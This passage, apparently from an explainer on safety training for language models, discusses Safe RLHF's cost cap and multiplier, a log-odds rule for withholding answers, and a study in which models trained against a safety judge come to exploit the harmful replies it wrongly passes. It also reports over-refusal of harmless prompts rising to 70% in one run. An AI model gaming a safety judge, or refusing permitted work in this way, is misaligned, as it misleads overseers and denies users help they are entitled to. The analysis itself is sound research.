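Under the penalty, the company would choose the middling model this year and the bold one next year, so harm would triple because helpfulness had become easier to achieve. With harm capped at 2, it would choose the middling model both times. But like the failure limits in aviation, a cap doesn't reward reducing harm below the limit. If a fourth model had a helpfulness of 69 and did no harm, the company would still choose the middling model this year under the cap, but would choose the fourth under the penalty.

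### Safe RLHF and its adjustable multiplier

Language models usually learn people's preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separates helpfulness from harm. Workers chose which of two replies was more helpful and, separately, which was more harmful. They also marked each reply as safe or unsafe, after checking it against 14 categories of harm. One model learned to predict helpfulness and another to predict harm, which the paper calls cost.

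Workers seem to have found separate questions easier to answer than a single overall one. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but only 62% when asked for one overall preference.

Dai and colleagues wanted every reply to have a cost of zero or less. That is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they capped the average cost instead. To enforce the cap, they trained the language model to maximise

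E[R] − λ × (E[C] − d)

and adjusted λ along the way. When the average cost is above d, λ rises and harm counts for more in the next updates. When the average cost is below d, λ falls and training concentrates on helpfulness. The multiplier is therefore a penalty whose size depends on how far the model is from the cap.

The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and trained it for three rounds. The share of harmful replies on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the final model more helpful. Part of the improvement came from new prompts that the researchers wrote between rounds to expose the model's remaining weaknesses.

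They also tried seven fixed penalties, with weights from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one aim at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still did worse than the adjustable multiplier, as judged by GPT-4. In principle, once the multiplier λ settles at some value, a fixed penalty of that size gives the same training objective. In practice, the adjustable multiplier avoids having to find that value by trial and error.

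However, Dai and colleagues capped an average cost that is not quite expected harm. The cost is positive for replies that people would call harmful and negative for those they would call harmless, so harmless replies can offset harmful ones. Nine replies with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 average −0.1, which satisfies a cap of zero. In a true measure of harm, the nine harmless replies would count as 0 and the average would be 0.8. The cost also partly measures confidence that a reply is harmful. A cost of 2 corresponds to an 88% probability that a worker would call the reply harmful, whether the harm is an insult or a poisoning.

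Later researchers changed the cap in several ways. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the finished model meets its cap, and proposes a guarantee that holds with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes replacing the adjustable penalty with a fixed one. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes an existing method that constrains the whole distribution of costs, which should make a few terrible replies harder to miss among many harmless ones. The paper's own method balances reward against cost as the model writes, without changing the trained model, much as Elkan recommended applying costs when making a decision.

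### Withholding an answer that raises the odds of harm

A 2026 proposal keeps the harm estimate out of the reward altogether. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a model learns only to predict what is true, and training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. A separate piece of code decides whether to release each answer. It asks the predictor for the probability of a harmful event H if the answer goes out, and again if it doesn't. It then compares the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if

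log-odds of H if released − log-odds of H if withheld ≥ α

Log-odds measure relative changes. An answer that raises the probability of H from one in a million to two in a million raises the log-odds by 0.69, and one that raises it from 1% to 2% raises them by 0.70. The rule treats these answers almost identically, although the second adds 10,000 times as much probability of harm. This makes the rule sensitive to very rare catastrophes, but applying it isn't the same as limiting expected harm.

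Small increases can also accumulate. If α is 0.1 and each of 50 answers raises the log-odds by 0.09, the rule releases them all. If the increases add up, they multiply the odds of H by 90. The proposal therefore includes a second limit for the whole period of use, but leaves open how to divide that limit among individual answers.

The researchers prove that the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most the product of two quantities, which they acknowledge nobody can calculate directly in practice. The bound covers only dangers that arise from the predictor itself, not honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, which are much of what safe-completion training is meant to address. The proposal is still a design, with some parts unspecified, so there are no test results to compare with OpenAI's.

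Designers have to choose H, and the researchers call this choice a very difficult normative question. Companies don't always answer it. Google DeepMind argued that one of its models could not cause "severe harm" by secretly pursuing its own aims, but according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers found the term undefined and had to supply their own definition.

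### Learning the judge's mistakes

Safe-completion training and Safe RLHF both reward a language model for replies that another model scores as safe. The language model can earn that reward by writing safer replies, or by writing harmful ones that the scoring model wrongly rates as safe. Training samples many replies and reinforces those that score well, so it could produce some of these harmful replies and make them more common.

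Lee, Moon and colleagues tested for this in *Jev-as-a-Reward* in November 2026. Their main judge was Jev, a commercial model that returns the probability p that a reply is harmful. They first ran it on 267 replies that people had labelled harmful. It confidently passed 30 of them (p below 0.07) and never confidently flagged a harmless reply. A policy trained against Jev could therefore exploit its tendency to pass some harmful replies.

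Lee and colleagues then trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, for 300 steps per run. The reward for a reply to a harmful prompt was 1 − p. Two other models, which played no part in the reward, judged which replies were really harmful. From these verdicts, the researchers calculated the share of harmful replies that Jev confidently passed, and the share of all replies to harmful prompts that were harmful and confidently passed. In the main Llama run, these two measures moved in opposite directions.

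| | First 50 steps | Steps 150 to 299 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies, out of all replies to harmful prompts | 10.3% | 3.0% |
| Share of the harmful replies that Jev confidently passed | 14.3% | 18.1% |
| Amount of missed harm, out of all replies to harmful prompts | 1.48% | 0.54% |

Training removed the harm that Jev could detect faster than the harm it missed, so the remaining harm was harder to detect. The amount of missed harm still fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, and the fall was statistically significant in seven.

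By contrast, missed harm rose when Lee and colleagues converted the same judge's output into a yes-or-no reward, which was 1 if p was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. It rose from 2.41% to 3.93% in one run with Llama and from 2.00% to 3.74% in the other. HarmBench, a standard test, would not have shown this increase, because the success rate of harmful requests on it fell from 28.7% to about 16.5% under the yes-or-no reward.

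The training method compares eight replies to the same prompt and learns only from differences in their rewards. With the yes-or-no reward, all eight replies scored the same for 92% of harmful prompts (compared with 70–75% when the reward was a probability), so the few remaining prompts had large effects. This may explain part of the rise, which was significant only for medical and mental-health prompts, but the cause is still unclear.

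The choice of judge also matters. When WildGuard, an open safety classifier, supplied the probabilities, missed harm rose in both runs according to one of the two reference models. The rise was significant in one run, from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of the replies responsible began with a refusal and then gave the user what they had asked for. The other reference model labelled only 18 of 310 such replies unsafe and so showed no clear change, which means a team that checked its training with that model alone would have missed the problem.

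Adding a stronger judge may not help much, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Another safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3, also failed on 15 of Jev's 30 confident misses, when about 3 would be expected by chance. People later found 10 harmful replies among those that Jev had confidently passed during training. Two much stronger models each caught only one of them.

The human labels were not a firm standard either. Of 60 replies that Jev had confidently passed and one reference model had flagged, only 13.3% had a final human label of "harmful", so much less harm was getting through than the reference models' flags had suggested. But the two labellers barely agreed with each other, scoring 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and they did not both call any of these replies harmful. Without a single true label for each reply, it is hard to say how much harm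 Jev misses.

Training to lower measured harm also made the models less helpful in some runs. Llama models trained on the basic reward gave less helpful answers than the original model at every checkpoint. When the reward included a helpfulness term for the other prompts, Llama finished its two runs ahead of the original model, winning 59% and 53% of comparisons, and the success rate on HarmBench was at most 3.3% at the end of training. With the same reward, one Qwen run went from refusing 18% of a set of harmless but risky-looking prompts to refusing 70%.

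These results are encouraging for probability rewards, but they come from small models and short runs. They also count harmful replies equally, regardless of how severe the harm is. In the main run, missed harm became 2.7 times rarer, but if the remaining misses were 2.7 times as harmful on average, the expected harm from misses would not have changed.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to OpenAI's method. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, a plain refusal of a harmful prompt already earned nearly the full reward, so a model could gain little from a harmful response that the judge mistook for safe. Safe-completion training also rewards helpfulness on those prompts. In the fireworks example, the general overview earned 0.6, but full instructions that the judge mistook for safe would earn the maximum of 1.0. A judge's mistakes can therefore increase a model's reward more under safe-completion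 training, and an experiment like Lee and colleagues' with r = u × s would show whether models learn to exploit them.
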